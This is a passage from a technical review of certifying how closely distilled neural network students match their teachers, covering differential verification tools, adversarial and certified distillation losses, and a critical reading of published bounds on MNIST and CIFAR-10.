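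They therefore propose a property that leaves out the close calls. The student must choose the same label as the teacher on every input where the teacher's confidence is at least δ, for some δ of ½ or more (a threshold unrelated to the confidence gap δ*). To check this without handling softmax exactly, they turn the condition on confidence into conditions on logits. If the teacher's confidence in class i is at least δ, every other class has a confidence of at most 1 − δ. The ratio of two confidences is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so for every other class j

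zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))

For δ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 2.20. These inequalities are linear, so they define a polytope, a region with flat sides, in the space of the teacher's logits. For each pair of classes, VeryDiff then solves a linear program to find the largest amount by which the student's logit for class j can exceed its logit for class i, while the teacher's logits stay in the polytope and the difference between the networks stays within its bounds. If this maximum is not above 0 for any pair, the property holds. The margin of 2.20 makes the difference bound useful, because the student's margin can be somewhat smaller than the teacher's and the student will still choose the same label.

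With two classes, the polytope is exact. With more, it also includes some inputs on which the teacher's confidence is below δ, because several logits can each trail the top one by only the minimum margin. For δ = 0.9 that margin is 2.20, and with five classes the teacher's confidence in the polytope can be as low as 0.69. The check is still sound because it covers every input it should, but the extra inputs can cause false alarms.

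The main test used small networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider into five types. Teuber and colleagues trained four networks with 40 to 160 ReLUs, pruned 10 to 50% of the neurons and retrained briefly, which gave 40 pairs. The input regions were boxes reaching up to three standard deviations from the mean of every input, far larger than the balls in the MNIST tests, and δ ranged from 0.5 to 1 − 10⁻⁷. Of 1,600 queries, 1,427 had counterexamples, which is unsurprising because several of the pruned networks had fallen from about 75% accuracy to between 33 and 57%.

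VeryDiff proved 77 of the remaining queries and α,β-CROWN proved 18. The difference bounds explain little of this lead, because VeryDiff proved 73 without them. They seem to matter more for thresholds that someone might use in practice. In one case with δ = 0.9, VeryDiff proved agreement in five minutes with difference bounds, but without them it had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes. VeryDiff proved three queries only without the difference bounds, and all three had δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, which leaves very few inputs to check.

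This kind of agreement doesn't limit the confidence gap. A teacher with confidence 0.95 and a student with confidence 0.51 satisfy it if they choose the same label. Checking it also wouldn't have revealed the problem in the hospital example, because the property constrains the student only when the teacher's confidence reaches the threshold, and there it is below. Verifying the property with the two networks' roles swapped would at least show that the teacher chooses the same label whenever the student is confident, though the teacher's confidence in that label could still be low.

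### Students with unrelated weights

In all of these tests, the second network is a modified copy of the first, so the layers match, each neuron has an obvious counterpart, and most weights are close. A distilled student usually has none of these advantages.

A mismatch in shape is the smaller problem, because padding can equalise the widths and layers that copy their input could equalise the depths. The lack of a sensible pairing between neurons is more serious. Suppose the example student lists its two hidden neurons in the opposite order, with ReLU(−x) first. Its function and the true logit difference of 0.2 stay the same, but the differences before the ReLUs are now 2x and −2x instead of 0. The linear upper bounds on the differences after the ReLUs are x + 1 and −x + 1, which add up to 2, and the last layer adds 0.2. The certified difference is therefore 2.2, more than twice what subtracting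 the separate ranges gives.

Reordering the neurons would fix this case, but it would not be enough for a student with 20 neurons per layer and a teacher with 30, whose hidden neurons may have no close counterparts in any order. Even when one network is a modified copy of the other, the benefit of bounding the difference directly shrinks as their weights differ more. On networks that classify grains of rice, Teuber and colleagues measured median speed-ups of more than a hundredfold when the total weight difference was below 20, and much smaller ones for large differences. The benefit also fell when they went from two hidden layers to four.

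Differential verification therefore looks best suited to students that start as copies of the teacher, such as a network that is pruned and then trained to imitate the original. The joined network can still be used for other students, since it needs no pairing. Teuber and colleagues list student-teacher training among the uses of equivalence verification, and trace this use to two earlier tools that don't rely on similar weights. MILPEquiv, by Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz (2020), encodes both networks as a MILP. NNEquiv, from the 2021 paper on geometric path enumeration, follows sets of inputs through both networks. On the collision avoidance queries, MILPEquiv proved 16 and NNEquiv 37, compared with VeryDiff's 150. NNEquiv proved none of the 701 MNIST queries, and MILPEquiv proved 7 of the first 400.

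α,β-CROWN seems a better choice for a joined network of teacher and student. Its 175 MNIST proofs were for joined networks with almost 400 ReLUs, and the MNIST pairs of Lamb and colleagues have 230. An unrelated student would leave less to cancel between the branches, so it would probably prove fewer queries of the same difficulty. For the CIFAR-10 pairs, with about 3,950 ReLUs, branch and bound on the joined network would be far more demanding, and separate bounding may remain the only practical method.

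## Training students for a smaller certified gap

The tightness of a certified bound depends on both the networks and the verifier. If a student's ReLUs are mostly stable in the ball and its confidences barely change there, any verifier will compute narrow confidence ranges for the student. The training loss affects both properties.

### Four distillation losses

Distillation losses usually compare two vectors of confidences, p and q, by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

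KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is 0 when p and q are equal and grows without limit if qᵢ approaches 0 for a class where pᵢ does not. Many losses also include the cross-entropy CE(q, y) = −log q_y, the usual classification loss for an image with true label y. In the table, t and s are the confidences of the teacher and student, x is a training image, and x′ is an altered version of x that an attack found in the ball.

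| Method | Term with weight 1 − α | Term with weight α | Network that receives x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | CE(s(x), y) | KL(t(x) ‖ s(x)) | Neither |
| Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) | CE(s(x), y) | KL(t(x) ‖ s(x′)) | Student |
| Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD) | KL(t(x) ‖ s(x)) | KL(t(x) ‖ s(x′)) | Student |
| Faithful distillation | CE(s(x), y) | KL(t(x′) ‖ s(x′)) | Both |

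Goldblum and colleagues proposed ARD in 2020 to transfer a teacher's resistance to attacks along with its knowledge. ARD gives the student an image altered by an attack and trains it to reproduce the teacher's confidences on the original. RSLAD, which Zi and colleagues published a year later, also replaces the true label with the teacher's confidences. Lamb and colleagues introduced faithful distillation, which gives the teacher the altered image too.

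Matching a robust teacher only on unaltered images does not make the student robust. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained CIFAR-10 students with the same architecture as the teacher and attacked them at a radius of 8/255. The teacher classified 42.5% of the images correctly under attack. A student trained with only the KL term of standard distillation classified only 0.5% correctly, although it was more accurate than the teacher on unaltered images. A student trained with ARD's KL term reached 41.6%, and one trained with RSLAD reached 42.4%.

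### One step of faithful distillation

Written out with its temperature T, the faithful loss is

loss = α · T² · KL(t(x′; T) ‖ s(x′; T)) + (1 − α) · CE(s(x; 1), y)

where x′ is the input in the ball that maximises the KL divergence between the two networks. (Lamb and colleagues list the student first in the KL term, probably only as a matter of notation.) Dividing the logits by T shrinks the gradients of the KL term by roughly T², and the factor T² compensates for this. The weight α sets how much the student learns from the teacher rather than from the labels.

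On MNIST, with α = 0.5 and T = 2, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images. The teacher has already been through adversarial training, and its weights stay fixed.
2. For each image, search the ball of radius 0.2 for x′ by PGD. The search takes ten steps of size 0.05 and aims to maximise the KL divergence between the two networks.
3. Run both networks on the final x′ at temperature 2, and the student on the original x at temperature 1.
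4. Add the two terms. The KL divergence has a weight of 0.5 · 2² = 2 and the cross-entropy a weight of 0.5.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's weights and update them.

The search starts again each time the same image comes up, because the student has changed and may now differ from the teacher elsewhere in the ball.

The example pair shows why it matters which network receives x′ as input. Let the student's first logit be 1 + w|x|, where w is the only trainable weight and starts at 0.8, and let x = 0 be the only training input. Standard distillation never changes w because w has no effect at x = 0. In faithful distillation, the search moves to an end of the interval, where the teacher's confidence in the first class is 0.881 and the student's is 0.858. At temperature 1, the slope of the KL divergence with respect to the student's logit is the student's confidence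 minus the teacher's, or −0.023. The update therefore raises w, and training continues until w = 1, where the student is an exact copy of the teacher.

RSLAD also moves the student's input to x = ±1, but it compares the student's confidence there, 0.858, with the teacher's confidence at x = 0, which is 0.731. The slope is now +0.127, so the update lowers w. Training ends at w = 0, where the student's confidence is 0.731 everywhere. This student's true gap from the teacher is 0.150 and the faithfully distilled student's is 0, but separate bounding gives both the same certified bound of 0.150.

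The weight α also affects the bounds. Lamb and colleagues trained faithful CIFAR-10 students with three values of α and bounded their gaps at a radius of 4/255. Raising α from 0.5 to 1, which drops the labels entirely, lowered the average certified bound from 0.525 to 0.474 and the average attack bound from 0.199 to 0.187. The attack bound was highest, at 0.212, when α was 0.75, so it did not fall steadily as α rose. In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, they used α = 1 for the faithful student but 0.5 for the other three students, so differences on that dataset don't isolate the effect of showing x′ to both networks.

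### When faithful distillation and RSLAD agree

Lamb and colleagues argue that the two methods should give very similar bounds in the limit. As adversarial training makes the teacher more robust, its confidences at x′ approach its confidences at x. The student then has almost the same target whether the teacher is given the altered image or the original.

This is right about the KL term on x′, but the other terms still differ. If t(x′) equals t(x), the faithful loss in the table becomes ARD's loss, which keeps the true labels, rather than RSLAD's. In that limit, it still chooses x′ the way RSLAD does, as the input where the student departs most from the teacher's confidences on the original image.

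The two methods would produce the same student if the teacher's confidence were constant across the ball, but the confidence of real teachers varies considerably. Attacks at radius 0.2 reduced the MNIST teacher's accuracy from 97.9% to 90.0%, so its label, and therefore its confidences, changed on at least 7.9% of the test images. In the example pair, the teacher's confidence changes by 0.150 across the ball, which is enough to make the two methods move w in opposite directions.

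### Why training on attacks does not minimise a certified bound

Each of these losses depends on the networks' outputs at one or two inputs per image. In faithful distillation, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the two networks' confidences in any class at x′ differ by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence at x′. Like an attack bound, however, this divergence is only a lower bound on the largest divergence in the ball.

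Training can therefore reduce the loss by shrinking the gap at the inputs that the search finds, while the gap stays large at inputs it misses. Even if the search were perfect, the loss would not account for the relaxation errors or the width floor that separate the certified bound from δ*.

Training on attacks may still lower the certified bound indirectly, since the outputs of a network that resists attacks tend to vary less within the ball. In Lamb and colleagues' tests, all three adversarial methods gave much lower certified bounds than standard distillation at small radii. But robustness to attacks does not make a network easy to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 73% of test images correctly under attack at a radius of 2/255. With up to 600 seconds per image,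 a branch-and-bound verifier could prove the correct label for only 1.2% of the first 500 images.

### Certified training

Certified training replaces the attack with a bound. For every training image, it computes the smallest lead mⱼ that the true class could have over each other class j in the ball. Putting these worst-case leads into the cross-entropy gives

certified loss = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ))

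This loss is an upper limit on the true cross-entropy anywhere in the ball. It equals −log L, where L is the lower end of the certified confidence range for the true class, so minimising the loss raises L.

If this limit is L_t for the teacher and L_s for the student, then the confidence gap is at most

1 − min(L_t, L_s)

Suppose each network has a certified lower limit on its confidence in the true class. Both networks' confidences in that class then lie between the smaller limit and 1, and their confidences in any other class lie between 0 and 1 minus the smaller limit. If both limits are at least 0.95, the gap cannot exceed 0.05. Certified training could therefore produce a small certified gap without comparing the two networks, but only if it works for both of them.

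Interval arithmetic is the usual way to compute the leads, even though it gives the loosest bounds. Training with tighter relaxations has repeatedly produced worse networks. Melis and colleagues report that Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to discontinuities that make the tighter bounds hard to optimise.

A small change to the example shows such a jump. Suppose the first logit of a network in training is 1 + ReLU(x + b) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1. When b is just below 0, CROWN's area rule uses the lower line 0 for the first ReLU and −x for the second, so its lower bound on the logit is 0, at x = 1. When b reaches 0, the rule switches to the line x + b for the first ReLU, the x terms cancel, and the bound jumps to 1. The bound's slope with respect to b is 0 just before the jump, so the gradient does not indicate that a slightly larger b would give a much better bound. Interval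 arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 both before and after the jump.

The looseness of interval bounds also depends on the network's weights, which training can change. Mao and colleagues, as cited by Melis and colleagues, found that training with interval bounds tightens those bounds relative to the network's true output range, whereas training with other relaxations does not. Loose bounds during training need not loosen the final certificate, because the verifier that runs afterward can use a method other than intervals.

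But training on intervals alone restricts the network too much. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues list its accuracy as 67.5% on unaltered images and its certified accuracy as 56.0%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network predicts the correct label throughout the ball. MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss, reaches 78.8% and 64.4%. The weight on the interval loss, κ, can be very small. De Palma uses 0.004 for MTL-IBP at this radius and 0.5 at 8/255. The mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the guarantee is still sound because it comes from the verifier.

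### Distillation within certified training

In 2022, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, used distillation to make certified training faster. Their certificates come from randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and returns the label that the network chooses most often. If the top label has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up p₂, the smoothed label cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

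(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The probabilities come from sampling, so the certificate holds only with high probability, such as 0.99.

Certified Robustness Transfer gives the teacher and student the same noisy image and trains the student to minimise the Euclidean distance between their confidence vectors. If the teacher gives the true class high confidence under noise and the student matches it, the student's p₁ is high as well. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the teacher's average certified radius was 0.550. Three students with newer architectures reached 0.554 to 0.564, slightly more than the same architectures reached when trained directly with SmoothMix, the method used to train the teacher.

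Training the three students took 11.7 hours, or 30.7 including the teacher's 19, instead of 96.2. On ImageNet, the students did little better than their smaller teachers. One student reached 0.661 with a teacher at 0.653, whereas training the student's architecture directly gave 0.799. The method also failed with a teacher trained on deterministic bounds. That teacher had an average radius of only 0.064, and its student reached 0.065.

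De Palma's February 2026 paper returns to deterministic certificates for ℓ∞ balls. The teacher is adversarially trained, has the same seven-layer convolutional architecture as the student, and is more accurate than networks from certified training. The student learns from the teacher's features, the activations just before the last linear layer. If h_s and h_t are the student's and teacher's features, the ideal distillation loss would be the largest value of ‖h_s(x′) − h_t(x)‖² over all x′ in the ball around x.

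An attack gives a lower bound on this loss, and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound. The upper bound is the sum, over all features, of the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of the student's interval. De Palma's main method, CC-Dist, uses a weight κ to shrink each interval towards the student's feature at the attacked input. It then adds the resulting loss to CC-IBP, a certified training loss that also uses κ to mix the logit differences from the attack and from interval arithmetic.

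AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, leaves the teacher out of the interval computation entirely:

loss = (1 − κ) · KL(t(x) ‖ s(x′)) + κ · certified loss

The first term is ARD's KL term at temperature 1. With a hard label, the attack loss keeps falling as the true class's logit grows relative to the others, so it never reaches a minimum. The teacher's confidences give the loss a finite minimum, where the logit of class i exceeds that of class j by log(tᵢ/tⱼ). Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. The teacher and student again have the same architecture.

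The table compares both methods with CC-IBP, which uses no teacher. Its figures and those for CC-Dist are averages over six runs.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 63.51% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 34.89% |
| | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 35.05% |
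| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 26.45% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |

CC-Dist improves ordinary accuracy more, but AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy. The differences in certified accuracy are small, and De Palma notes that researchers in this area usually tune settings on the same images they use for evaluation. Melis and colleagues report an advantage of 5.4 percentage points over CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. For that comparison, they reran CC-Dist with a different teacher and got a certified accuracy of 59.8%, almost 5 points below De Palma's result. They acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the difference.

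### The certificates cover the student's label

These three methods certify that the student's label stays correct near an image, but none of them certifies the teacher-student confidence gap. A verifier can compute each certificate without access to the teacher.

De Palma's upper limit comes closest, because it contains both networks and holds for every x′ in the ball. But it compares the student at x′ with the teacher at x, and its purpose is training. ARD and RSLAD compare the same two outputs. To turn a bound of this type, stated for confidences, into a bound on the gap, we need the triangle inequality:

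‖s(x′) − t(x′)‖∞ ≤ ‖s(x′) − t(x)‖∞ + ‖t(x) − t(x′)‖∞

The last term is the change in the teacher's confidences, and bounding it requires verifying the teacher, which is the hard part in both 2026 papers. Melis and colleagues gave a verifier 1,000 seconds for each of ten images per teacher, and it verified none of them. When a verifier cannot prove the teacher's label, its lower limit on the teacher's confidence in that class is at most 0.5. If the teacher's confidence on the original image is 0.9, the computed range is at least 0.4 wide, and the width floor keeps the separate certified bound at 0.2 or more for any student. A small certified gap would therefore need a teacher that is also easy to certify.

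A bound on the difference between the networks at the same input would be a better training target than the separate certified bound, because an exact copy of the teacher could bring it to zero. Minimising the separate bound directly can favour a constant student over a faithful one.

### What a flatter student gives up

A student whose confidences change little in the ball can still be faithful if the teacher's confidences change little too. Otherwise, the flatness itself creates a gap. Let W_t and W_s be the true widths of the two networks' confidence ranges for some class. Between the inputs where the teacher reaches its highest and lowest confidence, the teacher changes by W_t and the student by at most W_s. Their difference therefore changes by at least W_t − W_s, and so

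δ* ≥ (W_t − W_s)/2

If the teacher's confidence varies by 0.4 and the student's by only 0.1, the gap is at least 0.15, however the student was trained.

Flatness can also reduce accuracy, because two images with different labels may be close enough that a nearly constant network cannot separate them. The drop was small in Lamb and colleagues' experiments, where the faithful student was less accurate than the standard one by 0.3 percentage points on MNIST and 2.6 points on CIFAR-10.

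Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered images much more. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher for AD-CERT was correct on 73.6% of these images and its student on 53.7%, so the two networks must choose different labels on at least 19.9% of them. At 2/255, they must disagree on at least 9.5%. The certified loss contributes to this disagreement because it uses the true label, not the teacher's confidences, including on images where the teacher is wrong or unsure.

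The weight κ controls part of this trade-off. Melis and colleagues varied it between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet. Lowering κ raised accuracy on unaltered images and under attack. Certified accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply once the interval term became too weak to keep the network verifiable. They chose κ for the student's certified accuracy, so the best value for a small confidence gap could well be different.

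## Certified gaps measured on image classifiers

Lamb and colleagues computed attack bounds and certified bounds for distilled classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained one teacher to resist attacks and distilled four students from it, one each by standard distillation, ARD, RSLAD and faithful distillation. Because the students share a teacher, differences between their bounds on the same images come from the students alone.

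The networks are small, from 230 ReLUs per teacher-student pair on MNIST to about 3,950 on CIFAR-10. The published MNIST bounds are for radii of 0.2, which was used in training, and 0.1. A radius of 0.1 lets each pixel change by about 25 of its 255 brightness steps, while the CIFAR-10 radii allow 4 or 8. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so they stay readable under changes that would make a small colour photograph hard to recognise.

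### The MNIST results

These are the averages over test images at a radius of 0.1:

| Student | Mean attack bound | Mean certified bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.106 | 0.731 | 0.625 |
| ARD | 0.078 | 0.262 | 0.184 |
| RSLAD | 0.072 | 0.290 | 0.218 |
| Faithful | 0.061 | 0.248 | 0.187 |

The faithful student has the lowest value in both columns of bounds, and the standard student has the highest. The order of ARD and RSLAD differs between the two columns.

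For every image, the true gap δ* lies between the attack bound and the certified bound, so the mean gap lies between the two means. That is between 0.061 and 0.248 for the faithful student, and between 0.106 and 0.731 for the standard student. These intervals overlap, so the bounds don't prove that the faithful student is closer to the teacher on average than the standard one. Proving that would require the faithful student's certified mean to be below 0.106. The attack bounds still make it likely that the faithful student is closer, if the search worked about equally well on both students.

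The standard student's certified mean is about 2.5 to 3 times as high as the others'. Since the teacher's confidence ranges are the same in every row, the increase must come from the student's ranges, which ordinary training does nothing to narrow. The attack bound of 0.106 suggests that much of the 0.731 is looseness in the certified bound, but 0.106 is surprisingly low for a student trained without attacked images. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Melis and colleagues, such a student lost nearly all its accuracy under attack. The comparison is weak because those tests used a different dataset and a much larger network, but it is a reason to try a stronger search before trusting the 0.106.

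At a radius of 0.2, the certified means for the four students range from 0.88 to 1.00. Since no bound exceeds 1, even a mean of 0.88 implies that at most 24% of the images (0.12/0.5) have a bound of 0.5 or less. The certificates were close to vacuous even though all the networks except the standard student had been trained against attacks at this radius.

The mean of 0.248 at the smaller radius is harder to interpret, because it could come from every image having a bound near 0.25, or from a quarter of the images having vacuous bounds and the rest having bounds near 0. To know how often a certificate will be useful, a user needs the distribution of bounds, or at least the share of images with bounds below some tolerance such as 0.1.

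### What lies between the two bounds

The difference between a certified bound and an attack bound has three parts, none of which can be negative:

- relaxation error: the certified bound minus the bound that separate bounding would give with exact confidence ranges
- subtraction error: that exact separate bound minus δ*
- search error: δ* minus the attack bound

In the example pair, interval arithmetic gives a certified bound of 0.222, and an attack that stops at x = 0.5 finds a gap of 0.015. Relaxation accounts for 0.07 of the difference of about 0.21, subtraction for 0.13, and the incomplete search for 0.01. Someone who saw only the two bounds might spend a long time improving the verifier and remove only a third of the difference.

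Lamb and colleagues do not separate these parts. The 0.187 for the faithful MNIST student could be mostly relaxation error, which a better verifier would remove, or mostly subtraction error, which would remain even with a perfect verifier because of the width floor. A large search error would be worse, because the true gap would then be well above 0.061.

Further runs would help tell them apart. An exact solver could compute each network's confidence ranges, and subtracting those would give the relaxation error directly. This may well be feasible on MNIST, where the teacher has 150 ReLUs and each student has 80, but it would be much harder on CIFAR-10.

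Attacks can also estimate the subtraction error without a solver. They could search separately for the input where the teacher's confidence in a class is highest and the input where the student's is lowest. The difference between those two confidences cannot exceed the exact separate bound. If it were near 0.248 for the faithful student, tighter relaxations could barely improve the bound. If it were near 0.061, the relaxations would be the more likely source of error, although the searches might also have failed.

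The search error is directly visible on the Fashion-MNIST image where 50 attack steps erased an apparent difference between two students. One student's attack bound rose by 0.06, more than three times the largest difference in mean attack bound between the adversarially distilled MNIST students, so one-step attacks could easily rank those students in the wrong order. Fifty steps are clearly better, but restarting the search from several random points would be a useful check.

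On CIFAR-10, the interval bounds on max-pooling add to the relaxation error, so this error probably accounts for a larger share of the difference there than on MNIST.

### CIFAR-10 and the weight on the labels

In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, the faithful student has a mean attack bound of 0.187 and a mean certified bound of 0.474 at a radius of 4/255. At 8/255, they are 0.245 and 0.864. Doubling the radius raises the attack bound by 31% and the certified bound by 82%. The true gap cannot shrink as the ball grows, but these figures don't show that it grows as fast as the certified bound. Looser relaxations in the larger ball could account for much of the difference between the two increases.

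Lamb and colleagues conclude that faithful distillation makes students more verifiable than the other adversarial methods do. On CIFAR-10, this conclusion depends on the weight α, which was 1 for the faithful student and 0.5 for the others. Their own ablation includes a faithful student at α = 0.5:

| Student | α | Mean certified bound, 4/255 | Mean certified bound, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, main comparison | 1 | 0.474 | 0.864 |
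| RSLAD | 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.873 |
| Faithful, ablation | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.907 |

With α = 1, the faithful student beats RSLAD by 0.023 at the smaller radius and 0.009 at the larger. With α = 0.5, it loses by 0.028 and 0.034. Changing α moves the faithful student's bound by 0.051 and 0.043, more than the difference between the two methods at either value of α.

This comparison doesn't establish that RSLAD is the better method, because the two losses aren't comparable at the same α. RSLAD never uses the true labels. At α = 0.5, the faithful student's loss still puts half its weight on the labels, while RSLAD puts that half on the teacher's confidences on unaltered images. Setting α = 1 is arguably fairer, since neither student then learns from labels, but it also removes the unaltered images from the faithful student's training, so the comparison changes two things at once.

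A cleaner test would train every student at α = 1, where the ARD and RSLAD losses reduce to the same term. The faithful loss differs from that term only in giving the teacher the altered image too. If all runs also used the same temperature and search, any consistent difference in their bounds would come from that change. The ablation can't provide this comparison because it varies α only for faithful students.

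MNIST gives a better test because the faithful student there had α = 0.5, so its loss differs from ARD's mainly in which image the teacher receives. Its attack bound is 0.017 lower than ARD's, and its certified bound is 0.014 lower. The difference between its two bounds is no smaller than ARD's, so the faithful student seems to imitate the teacher slightly more closely rather than being easier to verify. Its certified bound is 0.042 lower than RSLAD's and its attack bound only 0.011 lower, which fits the claim about verifiability better, but these two losses also differ in how they use labels.

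I think training on attacks lowers certified bounds a great deal on MNIST at the smaller radius, but I see little evidence that faithful distillation adds an extra benefit.

### Labels near the test images

Lamb and colleagues first ask whether the teacher and student assign different labels at points close to correctly classified test images. They do for the altered 3 described earlier, which the teacher labels 3 and the standard student labels 8. A certified bound can rule out such a disagreement only if it is small enough. If no confidence differs by more than δ, the lead of one class over another can differ between the networks by at most 2δ. The student must therefore choose the teacher's label wherever the teacher's top class leads by more than 2δ.

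With the faithful MNIST student's mean bound of 0.248, the required lead is 0.496. If only two classes have any noticeable confidence, the teacher would need a confidence of about 0.75 in its top class throughout the ball. A bound of 0.5 or more can never establish agreement this way, because no class can lead by more than 1. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where the faithful student's mean bound is 0.864, at most 27% of images can have a bound below 0.5. For the rest, the bound cannot establish whether the two networks agree throughout the ball, even if they do.

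### Variation over images and over training runs

The ± values beside the published means show how much the bound varies from one test image to another. They do not measure variation between training runs. The random starting weights and the order of the training images both affect the final network, so training the same student again could produce different means and perhaps a different ranking.

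Work on certified training gives some idea of how much results vary between runs. De Palma repeated each main experiment six times and reported 95% confidence intervals over the runs. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy was 35.05 ± 0.50% with a teacher and 34.89 ± 0.39% without one, a difference small enough that a single pair of runs could have favored either method. On TinyImageNet, adding a teacher raised average certified accuracy by 0.85 points over four runs, but the intervals still overlapped. These figures are for a different quantity and larger networks, so they don't show how much the 2023 bounds would vary, but they give good reason to doubt that a difference of 0.009 between two single students is meaningful.

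The spread over images can overstate the uncertainty in comparing two students, because some images are difficult for both. Subtracting the students' bounds image by image removes this shared difficulty, and the spread of those differences would show how precisely the sample measures the difference between the students. It would still leave out the variation between training runs.

The number of images matters as well. Lamb and colleagues report an accuracy of 63.09% for their CIFAR-10 teacher, but a table in their appendix gives 72.0%. The appendix percentages are whole numbers, so the table may be based on a sample of only 100 images, or a smaller number such as 50. It may instead describe a different network or contain an error.

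A small sample could explain the discrepancy, but a gap this large would be unlikely even then. If the teacher's accuracy is 63.09%, it would classify at least 72 of 100 random images correctly about 4% of the time, and at least 36 of 50 about 12% of the time. On the full test set of 10,000 images, chance would almost never shift the result by 2 points.

If the certified bounds also come from about 100 images, their means could be imprecise. Values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.474 can have a standard deviation of up to 0.5, so the standard error of the mean could be as high as 0.05. The actual error is probably smaller, and smaller still for paired differences, but RSLAD and the faithful student differ by only 0.023 at 4/255.

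Which images are used can matter even more than how many. When De Palma compared students with their teachers, he used only the first 500 test images to save computation. On a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the student's certified accuracy was 5.6% on those images, compared with an average of 14.12% over six runs in the main evaluation. On TinyImageNet, the accuracy was higher on the first 500 images, at 32.6% compared with 27.61%. A random sample of 500 images would very rarely produce a difference as large as the one on ImageNet, so the first 500 images in that test set are probably not typical of the rest.

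### Later measurements

No one seems to have replicated the 2023 measurements, and no later study seems to have certified the confidence gap between a distilled student and its teacher. Lamb and colleagues published the measurements as a preprint, so the numbers above have had little independent checking.

The closest later results certify each network's label separately. In De Palma's teacher-student comparison, the CIFAR-10 student had a certified accuracy of 35.8% at 8/255, and its teacher had 0.0%. The teacher did best on TinyImageNet at 1/255, where the student had 32.6% and the teacher 17.4%. With such teachers, bounding each network separately would give loose bounds on the gap for most images because of the width floor, even though the students are much easier to verify.

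Teuber and colleagues do certify differences between two networks, but their second network is a pruned copy of the first, in some cases retrained.

Vengertsev and Sherman measured confidence differences for distilled language models on unaltered text. Across the six tasks, the root-mean-square difference σ on held-out data ranged from 0.046 to 0.100 for the six-layer student and from 0.075 to 0.129 for the four-layer student.

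Retuning the training also did not reliably help the smaller student. On RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it lowered σ from 0.109 to 0.069 on the training data but raised it from 0.107 to 0.119 on held-out data. The held-out set has only 277 examples, so the increase may be noise, but the large improvement on the training data evidently did not carry over, even to unaltered sentences.

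## What a certificate guarantees about a distilled model, and what it does not

For one CIFAR-10 test image, Lamb and colleagues list a certified bound of 0.145 between the teacher and the faithful student at a radius of 4/255. This guarantees that, for any image whose pixel values are all within 4 brightness steps of this one's, these two networks at temperature 1 differ by at most 0.145 in their confidence in each of the ten classes.

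A different image, a larger radius, another temperature or a retrained student would need a new certificate. Within its conditions, the guarantee holds for every altered image, including those that no attack would find. It does not involve the true label, so it does not show whether either network is right. If the teacher is confidently wrong, a small bound guarantees that the student repeats the mistake. The CIFAR-10 teacher mislabels 37% of the test images, and a student that matched it exactly would mislabel the same ones.

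The bound applies to each class separately, so it is weaker for sums. The total confidence of m classes out of C can differ between the student and the teacher by up to δ times the smaller of m and C − m. With ten classes and δ = 0.05, the total for five classes can differ by up to 0.25.

The bound also limits only the absolute difference in confidence, so it is weak when confidences are small. With δ = 0.05, the student may report 0.001 where the teacher reports 0.05, a fiftyfold difference. This is too loose for a system that reacts when a rare but dangerous class reaches a confidence of 0.01, because the student could miss cases that the teacher would flag.

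### Labels and thresholds

The student is guaranteed to choose the teacher's label on an altered image only when the teacher's top class leads the runner-up by more than 2δ on that image. A large lead on the original is not enough. Suppose δ = 0.05 and the teacher gives its top class 0.80 and the runner-up 0.15 on the original. The student agrees there, but elsewhere in the ball the teacher's lead could shrink to 0.04, and the student could then choose the runner-up.

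Agreement throughout the ball requires a lower limit L_t on the teacher's confidence in the class. No other class can have more than 1 − L_t, so the lead is at least 2L_t − 1. This exceeds 2δ if

L_t > ½ + δ

Both networks then keep the same label for every image in the ball, so the student inherits the teacher's robustness there.

This rule adds nothing when the verifier bounds the two networks separately, because the verifier has then already computed the student's range. The certified bound δ is at least U_t − L_s, so L_s is at least U_t − δ, which is at least L_t − δ. The rule applies only when L_t − δ is above one half, so L_s is also above one half, which is enough to prove the label. The rule can help when the verifier bounds the difference directly, because δ can then be much smaller than the two separate ranges imply.

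For a decision based on a confidence threshold, the student is guaranteed to make the teacher's decision only if the teacher's confidence is more than δ from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90 and δ = 0.05, the possibilities are:

| Teacher's confidence | Student's possible confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.92 to 1 | Both above the threshold |
| 0.93 | 0.88 to 0.98 | Open |
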